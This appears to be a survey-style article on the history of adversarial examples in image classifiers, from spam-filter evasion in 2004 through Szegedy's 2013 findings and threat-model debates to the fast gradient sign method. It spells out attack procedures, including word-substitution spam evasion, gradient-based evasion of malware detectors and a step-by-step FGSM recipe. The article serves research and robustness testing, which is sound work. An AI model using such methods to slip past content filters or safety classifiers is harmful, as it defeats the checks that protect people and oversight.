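# Adversarial Examples in Image Classifiers and Their Part in the History of AI Red Teaming

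## How small image changes were found to fool classifiers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network may label a photograph of a school bus correctly, then label it an ostrich after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. Computer scientists first published such attacks on images in 2013. Over the following decade, they developed a testing routine in which they state what the attacker may do, attack the classifier, harden it, and attack it again. Part of that routine later became part of red teaming, in which people or programs test a system by acting as its adversary. AI companies now use red teaming on chatbots as well as vision systems.

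### Pixels, losses and norms

A computer stores a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. Colour images need three numbers per pixel. The numbers run from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that black is 0 and white is 1. Much of the research uses three public collections of images. MNIST holds handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each, with 60,000 images for training. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. ImageNet is harder, with larger photographs in 1,000 classes, some of them obscure. Goodfellow (2018), one of the researchers behind the discovery, gives the example of the dhole, a wild dog that many people would not recognise, in the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*.

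A classifier is a function that turns an image's pixel values into a label. Typically it computes a probability for every label and outputs the label with the highest one. Training adjusts the function's internal weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is for a given image and its correct label. One common loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. The training program computes a gradient to find which way to move the weights. An attacker can run the same computation but keep the weights fixed and calculate how fast the loss rises as each pixel gets slightly brighter. Together, these rates form the gradient with respect to the image, which gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss fastest.

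The perturbation is the change an attacker makes to an image, and a norm measures its size. For example, if an image has only four pixels and the perturbation is (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0), the L0 norm is 2, because two pixels changed. The L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length, is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.5. The L-infinity norm is 0.4, the largest change to any one pixel. Some early work also uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, which is 0.7 here. The attacker's budget, usually written epsilon, is an upper limit on one of these norms.

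The choice of norm affects which image changes count as small. Goodfellow measured distances between MNIST digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. Under L2, the closest two images of different digits were a 4 and a 9, 2.83 apart. Random noise of at most 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 further than that, by 4.8, though it was still a 4. Under L-infinity, the noise moved the 4 by at most 0.3, while different digits were at least 0.76 apart. L-infinity ranks these distances correctly because it limits the change to each pixel, which stops an attacker from redrawing the digit by making large changes to a few pixels.

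### Spam filters came first

People were evading learned classifiers well before anyone did it with images. At a conference in early 2004, John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, described sending himself one message 10,000 times, each copy with a fixed number of random words added. He then used the copies that got through to train an "evil" filter that picked better words, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Armoring Spam Against Anti-Spam Filters* (2004).

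The trick works because the filters of the time were linear, meaning they gave each word a weight and added the weights up. Biggio (2025) gives an example in the conference keynote *Wild Patterns*. A stock-tip email contains "start" (weight +2) and "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year" (+1 each). The total of +6 is above zero, so the filter blocks the message. The spammer then writes "st4rt" and "b4ng", which have no weight in the filter, and the total drops to +3. Adding "campus", which has a weight of −4 because it appears mostly in legitimate mail, lowers the total to −1. The message now gets through, and a human reader can still understand it.

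In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled this mathematically as a game in which the spammer looks for the set of changes that flips the label with the least effort. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard filter missed 94 when the messages were unaltered and all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words. A filter designed to correct for these changes missed only 93, though it was given the spammer's strategy and the effort each change took. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek asked how much the spammer needs to know. With only public word lists and no feedback from the filter, adding 150 words or fewer got half of the blocked spam through. When the spammer could send test messages to the filter, 30 words were enough. Adding random dictionary words made spam more likely to be blocked, probably because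 so many spammers had already tried it.

### Following the gradient

An attacker can work out a list of the best words to add to fool a linear filter. This isn't possible with a nonlinear classifier, because the effect of one feature depends on the others, and for a while this looked like protection. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it themselves. According to Biggio and Roli's survey *Wild Patterns* (2017), Šrndić and Laskov's most aggressive attack worked half the time on a linear classifier, but on only 0.025% of malicious files when the classifier was a nonlinear support vector machine (SVM, a method that separates two classes by a boundary with a wide margin). Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the nonlinearity itself was protecting the classifier.

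It was not, and both men were soon co-authors of the paper that showed it. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, presented in Prague that September, used the gradient as a local substitute for the missing list. Their classifier computes a score g(x), positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and solves

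minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ d_max

where d is a distance and d_max the budget. The program takes a small step against the gradient of g, pulls the point back if it has left the permitted region, and repeats until the score stops falling.

Biggio and colleagues first showed the method on MNIST, altering a 3 until an SVM labelled it 7. The total change could reach 5,000 grey levels, about a fortieth of what 784 pixels allow, in steps of 10. The final image only weakly resembled a 7. The SVM was linear, although Biggio's keynote and a later account by Biggio and Roli both say the attack was on a nonlinear learner. The 2013 text specifies a linear kernel, and *AdversariaLib* (2016), which describes the group's own software, trains a linear SVM when it reruns the example.

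To test the attack on nonlinear classifiers, Biggio and colleagues used detectors of malicious PDFs. The attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove any, since removal tends to break the file. Linear SVMs almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions, and nonlinear SVMs failed after more. Neural networks seemed the most robust because their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and gradient descent stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that moved the file towards regions full of legitimate samples, which let it fool the networks too.

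They also tried an attacker who knows the features and the type of classifier but has neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects 100 files, labels them with the target classifier, trains a surrogate model on those labels and attacks the surrogate. The resulting files evaded the target only slightly less often than files made with full knowledge of it. Later attacks on image classifiers with hidden internals used the same idea.

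### The ostrich images

Christian Szegedy, then at Google, had found something similar in a different way. In Scale AI's *Christian Szegedy*, an undated interview, he says he made the discovery in 2011 but was too lazy to publish the examples for almost two years. Wojciech Zaremba, then at New York University, proposed a joint paper collecting several oddities of neural networks. Other contributors dropped out, and most of the remaining material was Szegedy's.

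The result was Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Let x be an image whose values all lie between 0 and 1, f the classifier and l a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. The task is to find the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm such that

f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r still between 0 and 1.

This is hard to solve exactly. A label jumps from one value to another and offers no slope to follow. So the team replaced the condition on the label with the loss, which is smooth, and minimised

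c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

within the same limits on pixel values. The loss here refers to the wrong label, so lowering it pulls the image towards l. The constant c sets the price of a large perturbation: if it is too high, the label never changes, and if it is too low, the change is bigger than it needs to be. The team searched over c and solved each version with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates curvature from the gradients of its recent steps. For a neural network the answer is only approximate, so the perturbations it finds are, if anything, larger than necessary.

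The changes that fooled the networks were tiny. Szegedy and colleagues published a set of altered photographs that AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The photographs had been chosen at random from those it classified correctly before the attack. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.006508, measured as the L2 norm of the change divided by the square root of the number of values. This gives a typical change per value, and 0.0065 is less than two steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The search for such changes succeeded on every image and every network the team tried. One network was a car detector the team had built from the features of a model with about a billion parameters, trained on YouTube images.

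The MNIST experiments show that not every disturbance of that size is enough. Gaussian noise (random changes drawn from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes of about 0.06, roughly a sixteenth of the noise, brought it to 0%. Accuracy had to reach zero because the search continues until each image is misclassified, so the important result is how small the changes were. Their effect depends on their direction, and random noise almost never hits on a harmful one.

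### Do the examples work on other models?

Szegedy and colleagues then tested the images made to fool one MNIST model on the others. The table gives the percentage that each model misclassified. "Linear" models have no hidden layer and differ in weight decay, a penalty on large weights. "Net 100" and "Net 200" have two hidden layers of that many units. The autoencoder model classifies images using features learned without labels. The first row gives each model's error rate on the unaltered training images.

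| Images made against | Distortion | Linear, weak decay | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | Net 100 | Net 200 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered) | 0 | 6.7 | 10 | 21.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Linear, weak decay | 0.062 | 100 | 11.7 | 22.7 | 2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Linear, medium | 0.1 | 87.1 | 100 | 35.2 | 35.9 | 27.3 | 9.8 |
| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9 | 76.2 | 100 | 48.1 | 47 | 34.4 |
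| Net 100 | 0.058 | 28.9 | 13.7 | 21.1 | 100 | 6.6 | 2 |
| Net 200 | 0.065 | 38.2 | 14 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 100 | 2.7 |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4 | 16 | 24.8 | 9.4 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0 | 10.1 | 18.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 15.6 | 11.3 | 22.7 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.1 |

The paper describes the share that carries over as relatively large, which overstates some of the results in the table. Most of the errors in the column for the linear model with strong decay are not evidence of transfer, since that model got a fifth of the images wrong before they were altered. The results for the two nets are clearer evidence. Images made against Net 200 fooled Net 100 in 20.3% of cases, and images made against Net 100 fooled Net 200 in 6.6%. Random noise of 0.1, a larger change than either attack made, fooled neither net, and noise of 0.3 fooled them in only 5% and 4.3% of cases.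 Images made against the linear model with strong decay transferred best, but fooling that model took more than twice the distortion.

All these models had learned from the same images, so perhaps they had picked up the same quirks in the data. To test this, the team split the 60,000 training images into two halves. Models A and B, which had different architectures, trained on the first half. Model C, which had the same architecture as A, trained on the second. Each model got about 2% of the unaltered test images wrong.

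| Test images altered to fool | Distortion | A wrong (%) | B wrong (%) | C wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25 | 100 | 5.1 |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2 | 8.2 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| A, amplified | 0.1 | 100 | 98 | 43 |
| B, amplified | 0.1 | 96 | 100 | 22 |
| C, amplified | 0.1 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.7 |

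At the smallest distortion that fooled the original model, the altered images fooled a model trained on different data only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for noise. But when the team scaled the same perturbations up to a distortion of 0.1, without changing their direction, the images fooled the second model 43% of the time. Noise of that size still had no effect. The two networks had no training images in common, yet they were vulnerable to changes in overlapping directions. This is the paper's most important result for security, because it means an attacker may not need the target model to fool it.

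### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that a network can do well on new images but fail on near-copies of them because adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the space of possible images. Each pocket is so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains a point from one, yet almost every image has a pocket close to it. The researchers compared the pockets with the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although every stretch of it contains some. They said that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial examples occur.

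A second calculation showed that the architecture did not rule out the pockets. For each layer of AlexNet, the team computed a ceiling on how much the layer can magnify a change in its input. The eight ceilings range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is nearly 800,000. A small product would have guaranteed stability, but a large one does not show whether the network is stable, because the actual magnification may be lower than the ceilings allow.

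The idea of pockets fits the noise experiments well but the transfer results badly. If the pockets are accidents of one network's training, it would be odd for another network trained on different data to share them. The idea fits the linear models even less well. A linear classifier divides the space into a few solid regions with flat boundaries, which leaves no room for scattered pockets, yet the one with weak weight decay failed at a distortion of 0.062, about the same as the neural networks. A rival explanation based on this vulnerability of linear models appeared a year later, along with a single-step attack called the fast gradient sign method.

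### Who was first

The Cagliari group around Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli worked on spam and malware, where an adversary exists from the start, and wanted to know how badly a detector could fail. By Biggio and Roli's account, Szegedy's group was trying to see what deep networks had learned. It looked for the smallest change that would alter an image's label and expected something meaningful, such as a new background or a reshaped object, but the changes it found were almost invisible. The two groups' optimisation problems reflect their aims. The Cagliari group limited the size of the change and moved the classifier's score as far as possible within that limit, as an attacker would who wanted to be sure of evading detection. Szegedy's group fixed the label it wanted and minimised the change, which suits measuring how sensitive a network is. Both methods need the gradient with respect to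 the input, and once a researcher computes that for a trained classifier, the weakness is hard to miss.

Many later papers trace the subject to 2014, when Szegedy's paper appeared at a conference. Biggio and Roli call this the field's primary misconception. They point to the spam work of 2004 and 2005, a 2006 classification of attacks on learning systems and a dedicated workshop in 2007. They also argue that researchers on deep networks later rediscovered surrogate models and iterative gradient attacks that were already in the security literature. Biggio was still making the case in 2025, with a slide headed "ML Security Did Not Start in 2014!", and Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues repeat it in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a survey of twenty years of the field.

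Goodfellow, who co-authored Szegedy's paper and says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it, agrees that Biggio's group published first, in 2013, and that Szegedy's paper followed late that year. But he calls the two discoveries concurrent and says his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is an e-mail from 2012.

Biggio and Roli are right about the dates. Attacks on learned classifiers had a formal theory by 2004, and the gradient attack and the surrogate model were both in print before Szegedy's paper was public. Their claim to priority on images is weaker, because the 2013 digit attack was on a linear model and aimed for a confident error rather than an invisible change. Szegedy's paper was the first published evidence that a leading image network would fail on practically any photograph after a change that people cannot see. It also came at a good time.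 Goodfellow argues that until about 2013, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers had reason to care about contrived ones.

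## Deciding what the attacker may change and know

Before running any attack, a tester has to write down a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defence needs one even if nobody expects a real attack on it. Without limits on the attacker, a claim of robustness is either impossible to test or trivially false, since an attacker who may do anything can replace the picture. Critics must also keep to the threat model if they want to refute such a claim. If a defence's designers claim that it withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful L-infinity attack may show that the defence is of little practical use, but does not refute the claim.

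### Goal and knowledge

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so it measures how easily the classifier can be made to err. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label chosen by the attacker, so it measures how far the attacker can control the answer. Their success rates aren't directly comparable. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count untargeted success only over images the classifier had labeled correctly before the attack, but targeted success over all images. In some applications, only one kind of error matters. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and gains nothing if a harmless file is flagged as malicious.

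Dong and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge. A white-box attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients, and knows how any defence works. A transfer attacker has the training data but not the model, and attacks a surrogate instead. A score-based attacker can only submit images and read the probabilities the model returns, and a decision-based attacker sees only the label. White-box tests measure the weakness of the model itself, while the other three measure what an outsider could do. A model may do well on those three only because the attacker knew too little.

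Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows the defence. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and queries can't reveal it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each image qualify, but a fixed secret vector added to the network's output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

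Assuming that the attacker has full knowledge can also be too pessimistic. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a social media site that bans users the first time they upload a forbidden image, which leaves an attacker few chances to experiment. But assuming that the attacker knows nothing is hardly realistic either. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone attacking an image classifier knows what it is meant to recognise and that its inputs are pixels, and so has a fair idea of its training data.

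### The usual budgets

Most of this research limits the attacker with the L-infinity norm, usually with budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used the first two in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) to train and test their networks, which they then invited other researchers to break. They wanted the permitted changes to capture which images look alike to a person, but they stated the two numbers without deriving them. Later papers reused these budgets, which at least keeps results comparable.

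The usual ImageNet budget is also a convention, and it has changed over time. In the benchmark by Dong and colleagues, the three ImageNet models with some form of robust training were all trained for a budget of 16/255, four times what is usual today. A robust accuracy on ImageNet is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which budget was used.

A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 of the 255 steps, so a value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 is about 76 steps, enough to turn a black background visibly grey. Digits often stay readable under noise of that size, like Goodfellow's noisy 4, but noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, according to Carlini and colleagues. At 0.5 the test is meaningless on any image collection, because the attacker can turn every picture into the same flat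 grey. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7.

Even a small budget allows too many images for a tester to try them all. Under a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 possible images. An attack therefore gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, and a better attack may lower it.

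A classifier can undo the changes of 0.3 allowed on MNIST by rounding, because nearly all the pixels are either black or white. A black pixel raised to 0.3 goes back to 0, and a white one lowered to 0.7 goes back to 1. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) added this rounding step to an ordinary network and measured 64% accuracy at 0.3 under their combined attacks, compared with 0% without the rounding. A high score on MNIST at this budget may therefore reflect the black-and-white pixels more than anything the network has learned.

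### Smallest change or worst error

Once the norm is chosen, a tester can look for the smallest change that causes an error, as Szegedy's group did, or for the worst error (the highest loss) within a fixed budget, as the Cagliari group did. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images for which the smallest change that causes an error is larger than the budget, so a tester who could find that change exactly for every image could calculate robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose five images need changes of 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14 steps, where 0 means the classifier gets the unaltered image wrong. At a budget of 8 steps, two of the five images need a larger change, so robust accuracy is 40%.

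Biggio and Roli argue that security testing needs a fixed budget for how much the attacker may change the input. They say the main misconception about adversarial examples is that they should be minimally perturbed. Using the whole budget to make the classifier confident in the wrong answer makes the example more likely to fool other models. Biggio and Roli note that several defences withstood minimal changes but failed against examples that were misclassified with high confidence.

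They also argue that minimal changes support guarantees only about an average perturbation, while a tester wants to know how far accuracy can fall for any change within the budget. This objection holds only if the distances are averaged. The full list of distances shows the accuracy at every budget, as in the example of the five images.

Either way, a single number is not enough. Biggio and Roli recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against attack strength. The following table shows these curves for two invented classifiers, with accuracy in per cent and the budget in steps out of 255.

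| Budget | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 96 | 88 | 70 | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| Classifier B | 88 | 82 | 75 | 58 | 40 | 24 |

A is better on unaltered images and at a budget of 2, but B overtakes it before the budget reaches 4 and is far ahead at 8. A tester who looked only at clean accuracy would pick A.

Measured accuracy can fall steeply as the attacker's budget grows. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), an ordinarily trained MNIST network classified 91.9% of images correctly at a budget of 0.03, 74.6% at 0.05, and 12.8% at 0.09. Testing it only at 0.3 would not have shown this decline.

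Rankings reverse in practice as well. Schott and colleagues compared Mądry's MNIST network with their own classifier, which learns a separate model of each digit and picks the one that best explains the image. At a budget of 0.3, Mądry's network was 88% accurate and theirs 77%. But the median smallest change that fooled the classifier, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, was 0.34 for Mądry's and 0.44 for theirs. A test at 0.35 would therefore have ranked Mądry's second. His network had been trained against changes of up to 0.3 and had little protection against larger ones. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues found a similar reversal between two versions of adversarial training (training on attacked images). The method called TRADES did better than Mądry's at a budget of 0.05 and worse at 0.15.

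Some researchers prefer to measure how often a random disturbance causes an error. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models and found that adversarial training usually lowered this rate more than methods designed to reduce such errors. But random testing can't replace an attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure.

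### Real attackers and the norm

All of this assumes an attacker who receives an image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that used these rules, many citing security as the reason. They asked who such an attacker might be, sorted attackers by what each may submit, and looked for a real product or service that fits each case.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
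|---|---|
| A given image, with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam and malware |
| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

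People who pirate a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers will put up with it. The example that defence papers cite most often is a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker could knock the sign over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. (What attackers of deployed systems actually do is a matter for the section on physical tests.)

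They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and submits ordinary images until the classifier misclassifies one. Defences often make this easier. The larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy on unaltered images after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training, so the share of ordinary images it misclassified rose from 4.8% to 12.7%.

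Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with this part and said so in the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. In his view, the trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. If a share p of the inputs comes from an attacker, the expected accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × robust accuracy.

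For the two invented classifiers at a budget of 8, B is the better choice when p exceeds about 22%. For one real defence, the paper gives a break-even point of 7.1% compared with an undefended model, assuming attackers stay within the stated threat model.

Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, concede that norm limits match real threats poorly, but defend robustness within those limits as a necessary condition for robustness to real attackers. An attacker who can crop or redraw an image can usually also make small changes to its pixel values, so a classifier that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against that attacker too. A norm is also easy to compute, whereas no simple formula can determine whether an altered picture has kept its content. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, since some of the best available measures of image similarity are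 themselves neural networks, with the same weakness that the test is supposed to find.

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe norm limits as necessary but not sufficient. They add that even this "toy" problem remains largely unsolved and that language models have no comparable bound.

The reply is a better justification for the test than for the defences. A low score is strong evidence against a classifier if attackers can set its pixel values directly, as they can with an uploaded file. The evidence is weaker if they can only alter an object in front of a camera, because they may be unable to produce the perturbation. A high score is much weaker evidence of security, and if the defence also causes more errors on ordinary images, it may make the product worse overall.

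### Changes that a norm misses

Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel or rotating it slightly makes no difference to a person, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms, because pixel values change sharply along every edge. Norms also don't account for an attacker who swaps one object for another, for instance by covering a stop sign with a picture of a different sign, or who changes the scene. Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which moving one object around in the background sometimes caused a detector to miss others.

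They tried two such attacks on Mądry's MNIST network. The first could change background pixels by any amount, but only those more than two pixels from the bright strokes. The digits stayed readable, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. The second drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using any information about the model, and needed a median of six attempts to cause an error.

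Robustness under one norm may not carry over to another. Schott and colleagues could fool Mądry's defended MNIST network by changing a median of 4 pixels out of 784, while fooling an undefended network took 9. On CIFAR-10, however, Dong and colleagues found that adversarial training against L-infinity changes also helped against L2 changes, so whether robustness carries over depends on the data and the norms.

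For defences claimed to be generally robust, Carlini and colleagues recommend adding random rotations and shifts, common image corruptions and increasing amounts of noise to the tests. The developers should not train the classifier on these changes, since the tests are meant to show how well it handles changes that were not in its training.

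## The fast gradient sign method, an attack in one step

Szegedy's group ran a slow optimisation for every image it attacked. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced a much faster attack for a fixed L-infinity budget, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the gradient once per image and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. The three researchers also took its success as evidence that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Other researchers have disputed that explanation since at least 2016.

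### Deriving the step

Let x be an image with n pixel values, y its correct label and J(x, y) the loss. The attacker wants the perturbation η that makes J(x + η, y) as large as possible while no pixel value changes by more than ε. For a neural network this is too hard to solve exactly, so the attacker replaces the loss with a linear approximation around x:

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

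Here g is the gradient with respect to the image, with one entry gᵢ for each pixel value. The first term doesn't depend on η, which leaves only the sum to maximise. The L-infinity budget makes this easy because it limits each pixel value separately. Every ηᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, whatever the others do, so the permitted perturbations form a box. The product gᵢηᵢ is largest at ηᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at ηᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. The best perturbation is therefore a corner of the box:

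η = ε · sign(g)

The approximation predicts that the loss will rise by ε times the sum of the absolute values of g.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, the gradient is (3, −0.1, 0.4) and ε is 0.1. The perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the predicted rise in the loss is 0.3 + 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.35. The second value moves as far as the first, although it adds very little to the rise, because an L-infinity limit applies to each value separately. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of the changes, so moving the second value that far would leave less room to move the first. Under an L2 limit, the same derivation gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

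### Running the attack

Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) set out the method in their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*. For each image, a tester

1. chooses ε, on the same scale as the pixel values;
2. runs the image through the model and computes the loss for the correct label;
3. computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels by backpropagation, the routine that also supplies the gradients for training;
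4. replaces each entry of the gradient with its sign, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the image;
5. clips any value that has left the valid range, so that −0.03 becomes 0 and 1.06 becomes 1;
6. runs the altered image through the model and records the label.

For a targeted attack, the tester computes the loss for the chosen wrong label t instead and subtracts the step, which lowers that loss:

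x′ = clip(x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)))

where ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the image. The choice of t affects how much a success means. ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and a model that confuses these two wolf-like dogs has done little harm. Some testers therefore aim for the label that the model considers least likely.

The attack is not guaranteed to work. The loss may rise without the label changing, or the linear approximation may fail between x and the corner of the box. A tester can try several values of ε and keep the smallest one that works, but the resulting images all lie along a single direction from x, and a smaller perturbation may exist in another direction.

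### How small changes add up

The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier with two classes. Suppose it has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by its weight and adds the results to get a score, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability. An image with a score of +2 gets a probability of 88% for the correct class.

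With ε at 0.1, the attack changes each pixel value by 0.1, lowering it if its weight is positive and raising it if its weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Together the 784 changes lower it by 3.92, to −1.92, and the probability of the correct class falls to 13%.

Random noise of plus or minus 0.1 per pixel is as large as the attack's perturbation under both the L-infinity and L2 norms. But about half of its changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The total shift has a standard deviation of 0.005 × √784, or 0.14, and flipping the label would take a shift of 14 standard deviations.

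If a linear classifier has n inputs and weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the effect of noise grows only with the square root of n. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the effect to "accidental steganography", because the classifier responds to a faint signal that matches its weights and ignores much stronger ones that do not. They add that a digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards all detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to smaller changes.

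In this example, the attack flips the label once the budget ε exceeds the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which is 2/39.2, or about 0.05. This threshold is low because the contributions of an ordinary image to the score largely cancel, while those of the perturbation all push it in the same direction.

This calculation leaves out clipping. If every pixel is either black or white, and its value is unrelated to the sign of its weight, about half the changes would leave the valid range. Clipping cancels those changes, so the shift falls to 1.96 and the score stays just above zero, at 0.04. Without clipping, the attack would appear to succeed, but the image it produced would be invalid.

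### The first tests

In the best-known example of the method, GoogLeNet, a large ImageNet classifier, correctly labelled a photograph of a panda, but after the attack labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The attack used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest possible change to a pixel value in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the values to its own scale. This example is a single photograph, and the measured error rates come from smaller images.

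| Classifier | Images | ε | Error under attack (%) | Average confidence when wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3s and 7s only | 0.25 | 99 | – |
| Softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1 | – |
| Generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5 | – |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4 | 1.2 |
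| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15 | 96.6 |

Logistic regression is the linear two-class classifier from the worked example, and the softmax classifier extends it to ten classes. In a maxout network, each hidden unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. The CIFAR-10 budget is hard to compare with the later common value of 8/255 because the team had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5.

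Logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. For this classifier, the attack finds the most damaging perturbation in the box, because the loss always rises as the score for the correct class falls. For the networks, the error rates under attack are only lower limits, since a stronger attack could fool them more often.

A budget of 0.25 is large for MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by arguing that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, so a classifier should handle changes of up to half the range, as human readers do. For the same reason, rounding each pixel to black or white would undo the attack, as it does at a budget of 0.3.

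They used the method to test rival ideas about the cause. One was that the errors came from each network's random quirks, which averaging several networks should cancel out. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and attacked the average, which misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits. Even when they computed the perturbation from a single member, the average failed on 87.9%. Another idea was that a model would be harder to fool if it also learned what real digits look like. The generative model in the table had learned this and misclassified only 0.88% of unaltered digits, but it failed on 97.5% after the attack.

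The radial basis function (RBF) network, which gives a class high probability only near a stored point in the space of images, did better. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Goodfellow and colleagues call RBF networks naturally immune in this sense. A system could use the low confidence to reject attacked images, but by the usual measure of robust accuracy, the network failed on more than half of them. The test may also overstate the network's resistance, because a single step computed from a linear approximation works poorly against a strongly curved function. RBF networks also generalise poorly to new images, and when the team tried to train deep versions that resisted the attack, they had high error on the training data.

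### Are neural networks too linear?

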